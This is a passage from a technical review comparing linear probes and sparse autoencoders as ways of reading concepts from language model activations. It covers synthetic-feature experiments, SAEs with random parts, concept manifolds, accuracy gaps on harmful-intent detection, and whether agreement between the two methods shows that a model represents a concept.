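The comparisons so far cannot show whether the probe or the SAE came closer to a real language model's features, because nobody has a list of those features. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from features they chose and check what each method recovers. They can also replace the weights in part of an SAE, or in a whole language model, with random numbers and see whether the usual scores fall.

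### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

The linear representation hypothesis claims that a model stores features by adding up their directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that even if this is true, a linear probe may not be able to read every feature back out when there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, so that $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The activation then determines all three strengths, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions and only one combination of those two produces it.

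Now train a linear probe to detect when feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 occurs only with feature 2, and feature 3 also occurs only with feature 2. A vector $w$ with $w \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ solves this perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. But since the directions add up to zero, $w \cdot d_3$ must be −1:

| Active features | In the training data | Probe score |
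|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | $z_1$ |
| 2 and 3 | yes | $-z_3$ |
| 1 and 3 | no | $z_1 - z_3$ |

When features 1 and 3 first occur together, feature 3 cancels feature 1 in the probe's score, so strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of only 0.1. If both strengths are uniformly random, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5. No other linear probe is perfect on the training combinations, so more data of the same kind would not help.

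A single thresholded SAE latent is also a linear classifier, so it has the same limitation. Its encoder row would need one set of weights when feature 2 is present and another when feature 3 is. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove more generally that an SAE's encoder cannot always find the right sparse code, even when the problem is solvable.

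Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an idea of the scale. If $s$ of $n$ features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows roughly as

$$s \ln \frac{n}{s}$$

To hold a million concepts with 100 active at once, a model needs about 920 dimensions times a constant factor, which was about 2 in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments. Reading the concepts linearly takes about 20,000 dimensions. A model with a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold all the concepts without linear probes being able to read them all reliably.

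Guarantees of this kind cover every possible combination of features, but a typical combination is easier because random overlaps partly cancel. With 100 features active at strength 1 in 920 dimensions, the interference in a linear reading of one feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/920}$, or 0.33. The probe would then have an AUROC of about 0.98, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would raise false alarms on about 6% of inputs for a concept present in only 0.01% of them.

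This helps explain why linear probes did so well on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average only 34 features are active at once, so by the same calculation the typical interference is about 0.21.

### Unseen combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with up to 10,000 features, usually ten of them active at once. As in the small example, the task was to say whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was active in the training data, the features active alongside it came from the first half of the list. In the OOD test they came from the second half, whose features had appeared in training only when feature 1 was inactive.

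The team compared linear probes and several kinds of SAE with classical sparse coding. Given a dictionary $D$, sparse coding looks for the code $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Iterative sparse coding finds the code for each activation separately, over a hundred or more small steps, and can correct an early mistake about which features are active. An SAE's encoder must produce the code in a single step, with the same weights for every input, an approach called amortised inference.

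One version of sparse coding learned its own dictionary by alternately improving the codes and the directions. Another version, called the oracle, used the true dictionary. The team then trained the same kind of logistic regression on each method's codes and, for the linear probe, on the raw activations.

The oracle was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations at every size, so the activations contained the answer. The linear probe and the SAEs were both less accurate. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored higher than the linear probe with up to 500 features (0.92 to 0.83), but lower with many more. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, which agrees with the results of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on real models.

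A linear probe that beats an SAE on shifted data may therefore still be far from the best possible readout of the activation. A high score for one concept also doesn't mean that a linear method has recovered the features in general. With 10,000 features, the team's linear readouts had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true feature strengths, yet the readout for the tested feature had an OOD AUROC of about 0.93.

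Scarce data probably made the largest experiments unnecessarily hard. They used 5,000 training examples with ten of 10,000 features active in each, so an average feature appeared in only about five examples. Real SAEs often train on hundreds of millions of activations. But the SAEs also did badly with just 100 features, where each was active much more often. Going from 100 training examples to 100,000 helped two SAE designs only slightly and made a third worse. Sparse coding needed only about 1,000 examples to reach 0.88 accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe and less for every SAE.

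### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is to blame

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have changed their explanation of why the SAEs fail. In the abstract in the August 2026 conference proceedings, they blame the encoder. They write that solving for each code separately substantially improves OOD performance, even with a dictionary that an SAE learned. In the current version of the paper, from October, they blame the dictionary instead.

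The experiment behind the new explanation keeps a trained SAE's decoder and replaces only its encoder with sparse coding. If the encoder were the main problem, this change should make the codes much more accurate. The team paired each latent with a true feature and measured the average correlation between their values. The original SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing the encoder did not meaningfully change their scores. Sparse coding with its own dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95, but dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 features.

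With one exception, the SAEs' decoder columns pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and correcting the columns' lengths did not help. The exception was an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents for each input (TopK), tested with 100 features. Its average cosine similarity was 0.93, and its codes had a correlation of about 0.87 with the true features on unseen combinations.

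The sparse coding had used a penalty 1,000 times as large as the one in SAE training, which might have made the comparison unfair. The results changed little across a wide range of penalties. But an appendix to the current version still reports that replacing the encoder consistently improves on the original SAE, especially on out-of-distribution data. Both can be true only if those improvements are small.

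The experiment shows that a better encoder cannot make up for a bad dictionary. It does not show that a one-step encoder would be adequate with a good dictionary, and the theorem by O'Neill and colleagues suggests it would not be. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) still treats the encoder as a problem, and proposes grouping similar latents as a compromise between one-step encoding and the heavier computation of solving for each input separately.

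Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran the methods on activations from two real models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and count the results as further evidence that the dictionary is at fault. These tests were not OOD. On Pythia, for example, they trained classifiers on 4,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 more, across eight standard text datasets, which measures how well the codes work on familiar kinds of text rather than on unseen combinations of features. The tests also have no oracle for comparison. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so they may be a poor guide to SAEs trained at the usual scale.

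A small trained model can provide a known answer if researchers work out how it solves its task. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* does this for a two-layer transformer that retrieves facts such as where Bob lives. The first layer stores each fact with an address that combines the person and the relation, and the second layer uses the address to find the right fact. A linear probe reads the address with 100% accuracy, and changing the address makes the model answer with the wrong fact, so the model uses what the probe found. The paper presents the address as structure that SAEs miss. The probe's accuracy shows that superposition does not always prevent linear reading.

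### Good reconstruction without the true features

Bad dictionaries are hard to notice on a real model, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues measured this using 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Their SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active on each input. Matching these numbers should have favoured the SAEs, since nobody knows the right numbers for a real model.

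The team counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. In the more realistic of two settings, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance there, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

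Low frequency cannot be the only reason autoencoders miss features. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The directions could therefore be learned from the data, but most designs learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the activations reasonably well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer such alternatives.

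This test packs features more tightly than many others. With 20 of 3,200 features active, the compressed sensing formula for the number of dimensions needed to recover the codes gives about 100 before the constant factor, and about 200 with a factor of 2. The activations had only 100 dimensions, so even someone with the true dictionary might have been unable to recover every code exactly. The low recovery rates are for the feature directions, though, and the TopK results showed that an SAE could learn those.

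*SynthSAEBench* leaves more room and makes the features more realistic. Most of them are arranged in trees, so a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite reconstructing activations poorly. Another design selects latents one at a time, at each step taking the one that best explains what remains of the activation. It reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features, because its more flexible encoder could exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

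Korznikov and colleagues tried their own four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. These are some of their results with 20 active latents, where similarity is the average cosine between each true feature and the closest latent:

| Design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
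| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last in this comparison, so the best design for recovering features seems to depend on the training settings. The designs that reconstructed better also recovered the features better. Reconstruction can therefore help rank SAEs in some cases, but it does not measure how much of the true dictionary an SAE has found.

Deshpande (2026) found in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction quality does not determine which linear readouts survive when an SAE compresses an activation, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that probes will work well on the reconstructed activation. An SAE can also preserve those readouts without learning cleaner concepts. In one matched pair of SAEs for Pythia, the design meant to preserve readouts did not improve probes restricted to a few latents.

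Chanin used artificial data to check the tests that researchers apply to SAEs. Two tests in SAEBench measure how removing latents affects probes. The first finds the latents whose removal most damages the probe for a given class, then checks whether removing them affects probes for other classes less. When 500 latents were removed, its score fell as SAEs on Gemma-2-2B trained for longer, which would mean that training made them worse. The second measures how well removing latents corrects a probe that has learned a misleading correlation. When many latents were removed, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower.

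### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features on real activations, so they tested how much the standard scores depend on learning the features. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as usual, except that they kept one part at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder columns, and another froze the encoder rows. A third let the decoder columns move but required them to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

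The table shows accuracy on the older SAEBench classification tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers use the best one or five of an SAE's 73,728 latents, chosen with labels:

| SAE | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

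With a single latent, a fixed random decoder lowered the score by 0.03, which is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for telling two single runs apart on these tasks.

A large dictionary can produce such matches by chance. Most random directions overlap slightly with the difference between the positive and negative examples, and a few overlap much more. If the accuracies of random latents followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 latents would score about 0.60 on average, and the best of 73,728 about 0.67. The chosen latent would also work on new examples of the same kind, because its overlap with that difference is real, even though nothing in its training would have made it represent the concept.

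The SAE with the fixed random encoder is the best test of this explanation, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained. Its accuracy of 0.638 is about 60% of the way from guessing to the accuracy of the fully trained SAE. The remaining gap of 0.083 suggests that training does make individual latents match these concepts better.

The more widely quoted comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, is weaker evidence that matches occur by chance. In that SAE the encoder was fully trained, so it could learn when each latent should fire. The team also drew the decoder columns from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the columns favoured directions along which the activations vary most.

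Even with its decoder kept near its random start, this SAE could have learned a good deal about the features without representing any of them exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature. However, a decoder column can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its start and still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, which is a strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions.

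The gaps were larger in other comparisons. At layer 19, a fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.806 with one latent, and the best partly random one scored 0.758. For another design, the scores were 0.813 and 0.736. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at single-latent classification in 21 of 30 comparisons, each based on three training runs. Trained latents usually match concepts better than partly random ones, but the advantage can be so small that a good score alone is weak evidence of it.

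Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training partly random versions of any new design alongside it and reporting scores for both. On these tasks, researchers should compare a latent's accuracy with that of the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size, because 0.5 is the right baseline only for a latent chosen before looking at the labels.

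### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another way to remove learning is to randomise the language model but not the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They also used the models as they were before training.

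They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 random latents from each SAE. To score a description, they marked tokens in a text and asked the language model whether the latent fired on those tokens. On the largest Pythia, the scores for trained and random models overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

In a control experiment, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector every time. The scores for descriptions dropped to near chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when activations have no consistent relation to the text, but it does not show that a model has learned anything.

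A transformer with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, and most words are rare, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word. Such a latent is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of language, or even add to it, but they do not establish the mechanism.

In random models, most latents fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if the model had learned more abstract features. A latent that fires on many different expressions of an idea is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires on a single word, even if their descriptions are equally accurate.

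Other comparisons have separated trained models from random ones more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer transformers in which descriptions of latents scored much better for the trained model, and their own smallest models showed a similar difference. In a study of chess-playing models, SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a latent for a single token cannot capture it.

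## What an accuracy gap shows about the model

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features when the data is artificial, but with a real language model they usually have only two accuracy figures. A higher figure for the linear probe could mean that the probe has found the model's own representation of the concept and the SAE has missed it. The experiments on the word "short" support this explanation. But an accurate probe may be relying on something else. Probes that flagged harmless questions about baking bread had excellent scores, as did one that detected ChatGPT's writing partly by its full stops.

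An accuracy gap is also an average, so it can hide differences between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's linear probe did better than the SAE probe overall, but the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 held-out datasets. Much of the linear probe's advantage came from a few datasets. On one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails and similar material, the linear probe was right 63.1% of the time and the SAE probe 26.1%. A small neural network on raw activations had almost the same pooled AUROC as the SAE probe (0.841 against 0.838). So a probe can trail the linear probe by about this much even when no SAE has removed information from its input.

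### Six explanations for a gap

| Explanation | What should follow | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is a human category, and the model has no single variable for it | Accuracy rises gradually as the SAE probe gets more latents, and a probe on the reconstruction does as well as one on the activation | Harmful intent, which took about 20 latents to fit |
| The model has the variable, but the SAE missed it or split it | A better SAE or a few extra latents close the gap | "Short", where another latent carried the S direction |
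| The reconstruction discarded the information | A probe on the reconstruction does worse than one on the activation | Harmful intent on shifted data |
| The concept occupies a curved or many-dimensional region | Each latent covers part of the region, and a group of latents covers all of it | Days, years and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B |
| The probe uses correlates of the concept | The probe fails when the correlates are gone | Harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones |
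| The layer, token or pooling rule favours one method | The gap shrinks or reverses when researchers change that choice | Pooling in the 113-task study |

Several of these can be true at once. One way to begin separating them is to train a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and split the gap in two:

$$A_{\text{raw}} - A_k = (A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\hat{x}}) + (A_{\hat{x}} - A_k)$$

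$A_{\text{raw}}$ is the AUROC of the linear probe on activations, $A_{\hat{x}}$ that of the probe on reconstructions, and $A_k$ that of a probe on $k$ latents. The difference $A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\hat{x}}$ measures the AUROC lost in reconstruction, and $A_{\hat{x}} - A_k$ measures the further loss from using only $k$ latents. If a direction is missing from the dictionary, the loss should appear in the first difference. If the concept is a mixture of many variables, or the SAE has split it among many latents, the loss should appear in the second.

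For harmful intent on shifted data, the first bracket was 0.048 with the original SAEs, so the reconstruction had lost some information useful for detecting harmful intent. Few other studies report this figure. Without it, a low score for a k-sparse probe could mean either that the information is missing or that it is spread over more than $k$ latents.

Correlates are harder to detect this way, because reconstruction can preserve a correlate just as well as it preserves the concept. Wang and colleagues checked for them by training naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same harmful and harmless prompts as their probes. Most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate, so a probe's near-perfect score on such data is weak evidence that it has found a representation of harm. But the DeepMind probe's lead grew on new jailbreaks, when it should have shrunk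 if the probe had relied mainly on correlates specific to its training data.

### What a good reconstruction can leave out

An SAE can lose a lot of information while its reconstruction score looks excellent. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. As a result, most of the variance in the activations can lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and do much worse on the rest. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

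$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the remaining variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The effect is smaller in the Gemma models. In the middle of Gemma-2-9B, the main direction has about 70% of the variance, so excluding it makes the unexplained share about 3.3 times larger. An SAE that left 10% of all variance unexplained would miss about a third of the variance outside that direction.

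Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining variance by 33.9% on Qwen but by less than 5% on the other models they tested, so massive activations are only one source of loss. They did not train probes for concepts, and the variance an SAE misses may be unrelated to the concept a researcher wants. Still, an SAE that scores 99.96% could have discarded that concept.

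### Google DeepMind's four explanations

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a classifier can learn from its training data: noise, which fails even on new examples of the same kind; spurious correlations, which fail only when the kind of data changes; and the true signal, which continues to work. Both their linear probes and their larger k-sparse probes did well on new examples of the same kind, so noise was not the problem. On shifted data, the SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. The team offered four explanations:

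- Harmful intent, as the training labels define it, may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then need many latents.
- Harmful intent may be a simple function of a few concepts, but the SAEs have not learned those concepts cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the important directions, so the classifier has to approximate them with the latents it has.
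- The dictionary may represent spurious correlations just as well as real signs of harm. Restricting the classifier to a few latents would then not favour the real signs.

The team guesses that several of these causes contribute. Better training could fix unclean latents and missing directions. Spurious latents would need pruning, although the team had already removed some of the shortcuts from the data, which helped both methods. If the model doesn't represent the concept in a simple way, the problem is more fundamental. The labels might also be fuzzy, because they depend on what the labellers consider harmful, but then it is surprising that a linear probe generalised so well.

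The dense probe's lower accuracy on SAE reconstructions suggests that missing or badly learned directions explain at least part of the gap. The probe can use every latent, so its accuracy should not depend on whether harmful intent is simple or complicated. Alternatively, the SAEs may reconstruct unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately, which would also be a failure of the SAEs but would not mean that they lack a latent for harm.

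Fomin's data support the explanation about spurious correlations. A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from latents but only 86.4% from raw activations at the same layer, so this irrelevant property was easier to read from the latents. However, removing the 14 latents that depended most clearly on particular datasets changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the poor generalisation.

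Mei and Ma looked at which latents change a safety classifier's score when a prompt gets a new context or format. They trained linear classifiers on latents from plain prompts and then kept the weights fixed. If $u_i$ is the weight on latent $i$ and $\Delta z_i$ is the change in its activation, the change in the score is exactly

$$\Delta s = \sum_i u_i\, \Delta z_i$$

For each prompt and type of change, the test used 20 latents that had shifted strongly and consistently in other versions of the prompt. On average, these accounted for 43% of the total effect on the classifier for Gemma 3 4B and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, counting increases and decreases alike. Sensitivity to how a prompt is presented is therefore concentrated in relatively few latents. But without the same test on raw activations, it is unclear whether SAE probes are more sensitive to presentation than linear probes are.

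### The model's categories and ours

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the 113-task study, argued that a large gap counts against SAEs whichever explanation is right. Either the SAEs failed to learn harmful intent, or harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts and a list of those concepts is less useful for safety than people had hoped. This is a reasonable argument about whether SAEs are useful, but it leaves open whether harmful intent is one of the model's concepts.

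One reader replied to Smith and colleagues that interpretability researchers should care most about the model's own concept, even if it differs slightly from ours. Suppose the model has a category that correlates 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A latent for that category would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but it would describe the model better. The reader suggested comparing how well the two methods predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a prompt, instead of how well they predict the labels people gave.

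The critic who doubted that even a perfect SAE would win the 113-task comparison also argued that a concept can have a clear linear direction and still break down into more of the model's basic features than a k-sparse probe is allowed to use. The argument appears in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by two of the study's authors.

If latents follow the model's categories, the model should have trouble where the latents do. The "living room" latent did not fire on the French phrase, but Gemma-2-9B presumably understands that phrase. The model might have separate English and French features, in which case the latent would be accurate and its description too broad. Or it might have a shared feature that the SAE split by language. The latent's failure alone doesn't show which is true.

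If latents are the model's own categories, separate training runs should also find the same ones. Delisle and Tan counted two latents as a match if their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Even after they removed the main direction, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in a second SAE trained on the same model. In ordinary training on GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match. In the Gemma models, by contrast, about 90% of the top 50 had a match. So the fact that training found a latent without labels doesn't show that it is one of the model's categories.

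### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Unstable latents could also result from concepts that do not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature or a day of the week. The activations formed smooth shapes, which they call manifolds. The days lay in a cycle, and colours formed a curved surface on which position depended on hue and lightness. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

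Suppose a manifold lies in a space of $m$ dimensions. An SAE captures it compactly if one fixed set $S$ of at most $m$ latents can reconstruct every point on it:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. The latents in $S$ then work like coordinates. At the opposite extreme, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold with little overlap. Dilution lies between these extremes, with many latents covering overlapping parts and no small group accounting for the whole.

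Researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than the manifold had dimensions. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives another example from the temperature manifold, where a latent described as "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

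As an invented example, suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle and an SAE has one latent for each day. A linear probe can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days with a straight line, so its AUROC for "weekend" is 1. The best single latent fires on only one of the two weekend days, so its AUROC is 0.75 if all days are equally common. The gap is 0.25 even though the SAE has lost no information about the day. Adding the other weekend latent closes the gap.

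With a different concept, the SAE probe would be more accurate. No straight line in the plane of the circle can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, but a classifier that adds up the three matching latents can. (A linear probe could still succeed if the days also differed along directions outside the plane.) The linear probe's accuracy depends on how the labels divide the circle, so higher accuracy on "weekend" doesn't show that the model represents it better than "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

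To find the other latents that represent a diluted concept, Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They warn that this method is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things. Searching for latents whose decoder columns point in similar directions worked badly, because latents for neighbouring parts of a manifold need not have similar columns.

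Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain several disappointing results with SAEs. Different training runs could produce different latents because many sets of latents can cover a curve equally well, and steering with one latent could fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. They did not compare the accuracy of probes and latents, so applying their account to accuracy gaps is an inference. The account fits best where adding a few latents closes the gap. It does not easily explain the accuracy lost on reconstructions of harmful prompts, because a dense probe on the reconstruction can use all the latents that cover a manifold at once.

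### Whether an SAE probe can only do less

The same reader who defended the model's own concepts also argued that the DeepMind comparison was unfair. Latents contain less information than activations because the reconstruction is imperfect, and the encoder is "basically linear", so an SAE probe could learn only a subset of the functions available to a linear probe.

Latents indeed cannot contain more information than the activations from which the encoder calculates them. But a linear probe cannot use all the information in an activation, and the encoder's nonlinearity can make some of it easier to reach. Suppose an activation is a single number $x$ for temperature, with mild weather at zero, and an SAE has two latents:

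$$z_{\text{hot}} = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad z_{\text{cold}} = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_{\text{hot}} - z_{\text{cold}} = x$$

The reconstruction is perfect, and at most one latent is active at a time. A classifier for extreme temperatures can add the two latents, which gives $|x|$, and flag anything above a threshold. No linear probe on $x$ can separate both extremes from the middle, because its score either rises or falls steadily from cold to hot.

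A linear probe on $\hat{x}$ cannot do it either. If the probe has weights $v$, its score is

$$v \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_i (v \cdot d_i)\, z_i + \text{constant}$$

so the decoder columns restrict the weight that each latent can have. In the example, the columns are 1 and −1, and the two weights must have opposite signs. A probe on the latents themselves can give each one any weight. The reader's claim is therefore roughly right for probes on the reconstruction and wrong for probes on several latents. It is only roughly right for reconstructions because $v \cdot \hat{x}$ equals $v \cdot x$ minus $v \cdot e$, and the error $e$ is itself a nonlinear function of $x$. If the error is small, the probe behaves almost like an ordinary linear one. The claim also holds for a single latent with a threshold, which is a linear classifier.

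In practice, classifiers on latents are sometimes more accurate than classifiers on activations. Fomin's dataset-identity classifier on latents was about ten percentage points more accurate than the one on activations from the same layer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a smaller difference on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Linear classifiers on codes from their iterative sparse coding were more accurate than classifiers on the raw activations on six of eight datasets, with an average accuracy of 95.8% against 95.6%. Classifiers on an ordinary SAE's latents averaged 94.6%.

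SAE probes can compute more functions than linear probes, so they aren't necessarily less accurate, but this ability seldom helps them much in practice. It can even hurt, because a classifier with 131,072 weights has more ways to fit the peculiarities of its training data than one with 4,096. That may be why Fomin's neural network, which could also compute more functions, did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar datasets.

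### Which method suits which claim

The evidence favours linear probes for testing whether an activation contains information about a human concept. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, for example, linear probes recovered information about the shape of neutrino events, although no single latent passed the tests for it. A researcher who relied on single latents would have wrongly concluded that the information was absent. Linear probes are also the better default for detecting a known concept, with exceptions such as Goodfire's detector of personal data.

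Neither method is clearly better for showing which categories the model itself uses. A probe is trained on categories that people chose, so its accuracy cannot show that the model uses the same ones. SAE latents can suggest other categories. In the neutrino model, for example, the SAE had separate latents for clean and auxiliary detector activity, which principal component analysis had combined in one direction. But SAE dictionaries vary a lot between training runs, so such a latent is better treated as a hypothesis about the model than as a discovery.

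Latents may have an advantage when researchers know about an unwanted cue but have no labelled examples that isolate it. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to use gender as a shortcut. In earlier work, he and his colleagues read descriptions of the latents and removed the ones related to gender, without the gender labels that an ordinary probe would have needed. Marks acknowledges that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which makes him less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

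## Whether agreement shows that a model represents a concept

A linear probe can classify a concept well by detecting something correlated with it, and an SAE can miss a concept that the model represents or split it across several latents. A cautious researcher might therefore require a probe and an SAE latent to agree on a concept before saying that the model represents it. Agreement would mean that the probe classifies new examples well, and that at least one latent classifies them about as well and gives mostly the same answers. The value of this requirement depends on how much agreement adds to the evidence, and on how often the probe and latent fail to agree when the model does represent the concept.

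### The argument for requiring agreement

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test score always mixes the trait of interest with effects of the method, such as a person's habit of giving extreme answers. A single method cannot separate the two. They therefore asked for convergent validity, meaning that different methods should give similar results for the same trait.

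Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods support it. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" an object or a result, and gives a simple probabilistic reason for doing so. If $m$ independent methods each fail with probability $p$, the probability that all of them fail is $p^m$. Two independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would both fail only 1% of the time. According to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), reviewers often apply this standard by holding back a paper until its authors have reached the same result in a second way.

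Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A probe can succeed even if the model does not represent the concept, for example by detecting a correlate.
2. A latent can match the concept even if the model does not represent it, for example by chance.
3. These errors have different causes, because labels determine the probe while SAE training uses no labels. They are therefore unlikely to occur together.
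4. So if both methods succeed, the best explanation is that the model represents the concept.
5. If only one method succeeds, its result may be an artefact of that method, and researchers should not claim that the model represents the concept.

There is plenty of evidence that sparse autoencoders and linear probes can each go wrong by themselves. The claim that their errors are unlikely to coincide is weaker, and so is the advice to withhold judgement when only one method succeeds.

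Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, criticises both of these steps in science generally. Scientists find it hard to know whether two techniques are independent, partly because they often calibrate a new technique against an old one. And when several techniques are available, they usually disagree, in which case Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless". In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that the virus could travel through the air. Health authorities still had to decide which masks to give their staff, and they could not use a preference for agreement to decide which evidence to trust.

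That conclusion is too strong for probes and latents, because a disagreement can point to the next experiment. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption by asking why a latent had missed words that the probe got right. The ablation settled the question, and someone following the agreement rule would have had no reason to run it.

Stegenga also points out that results from different techniques can be hard to compare. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the best latent has 0.80, it isn't obvious whether they agree. The rule needs a threshold for agreement, and the argument for the rule provides no basis for choosing one.

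### How independent the two methods are

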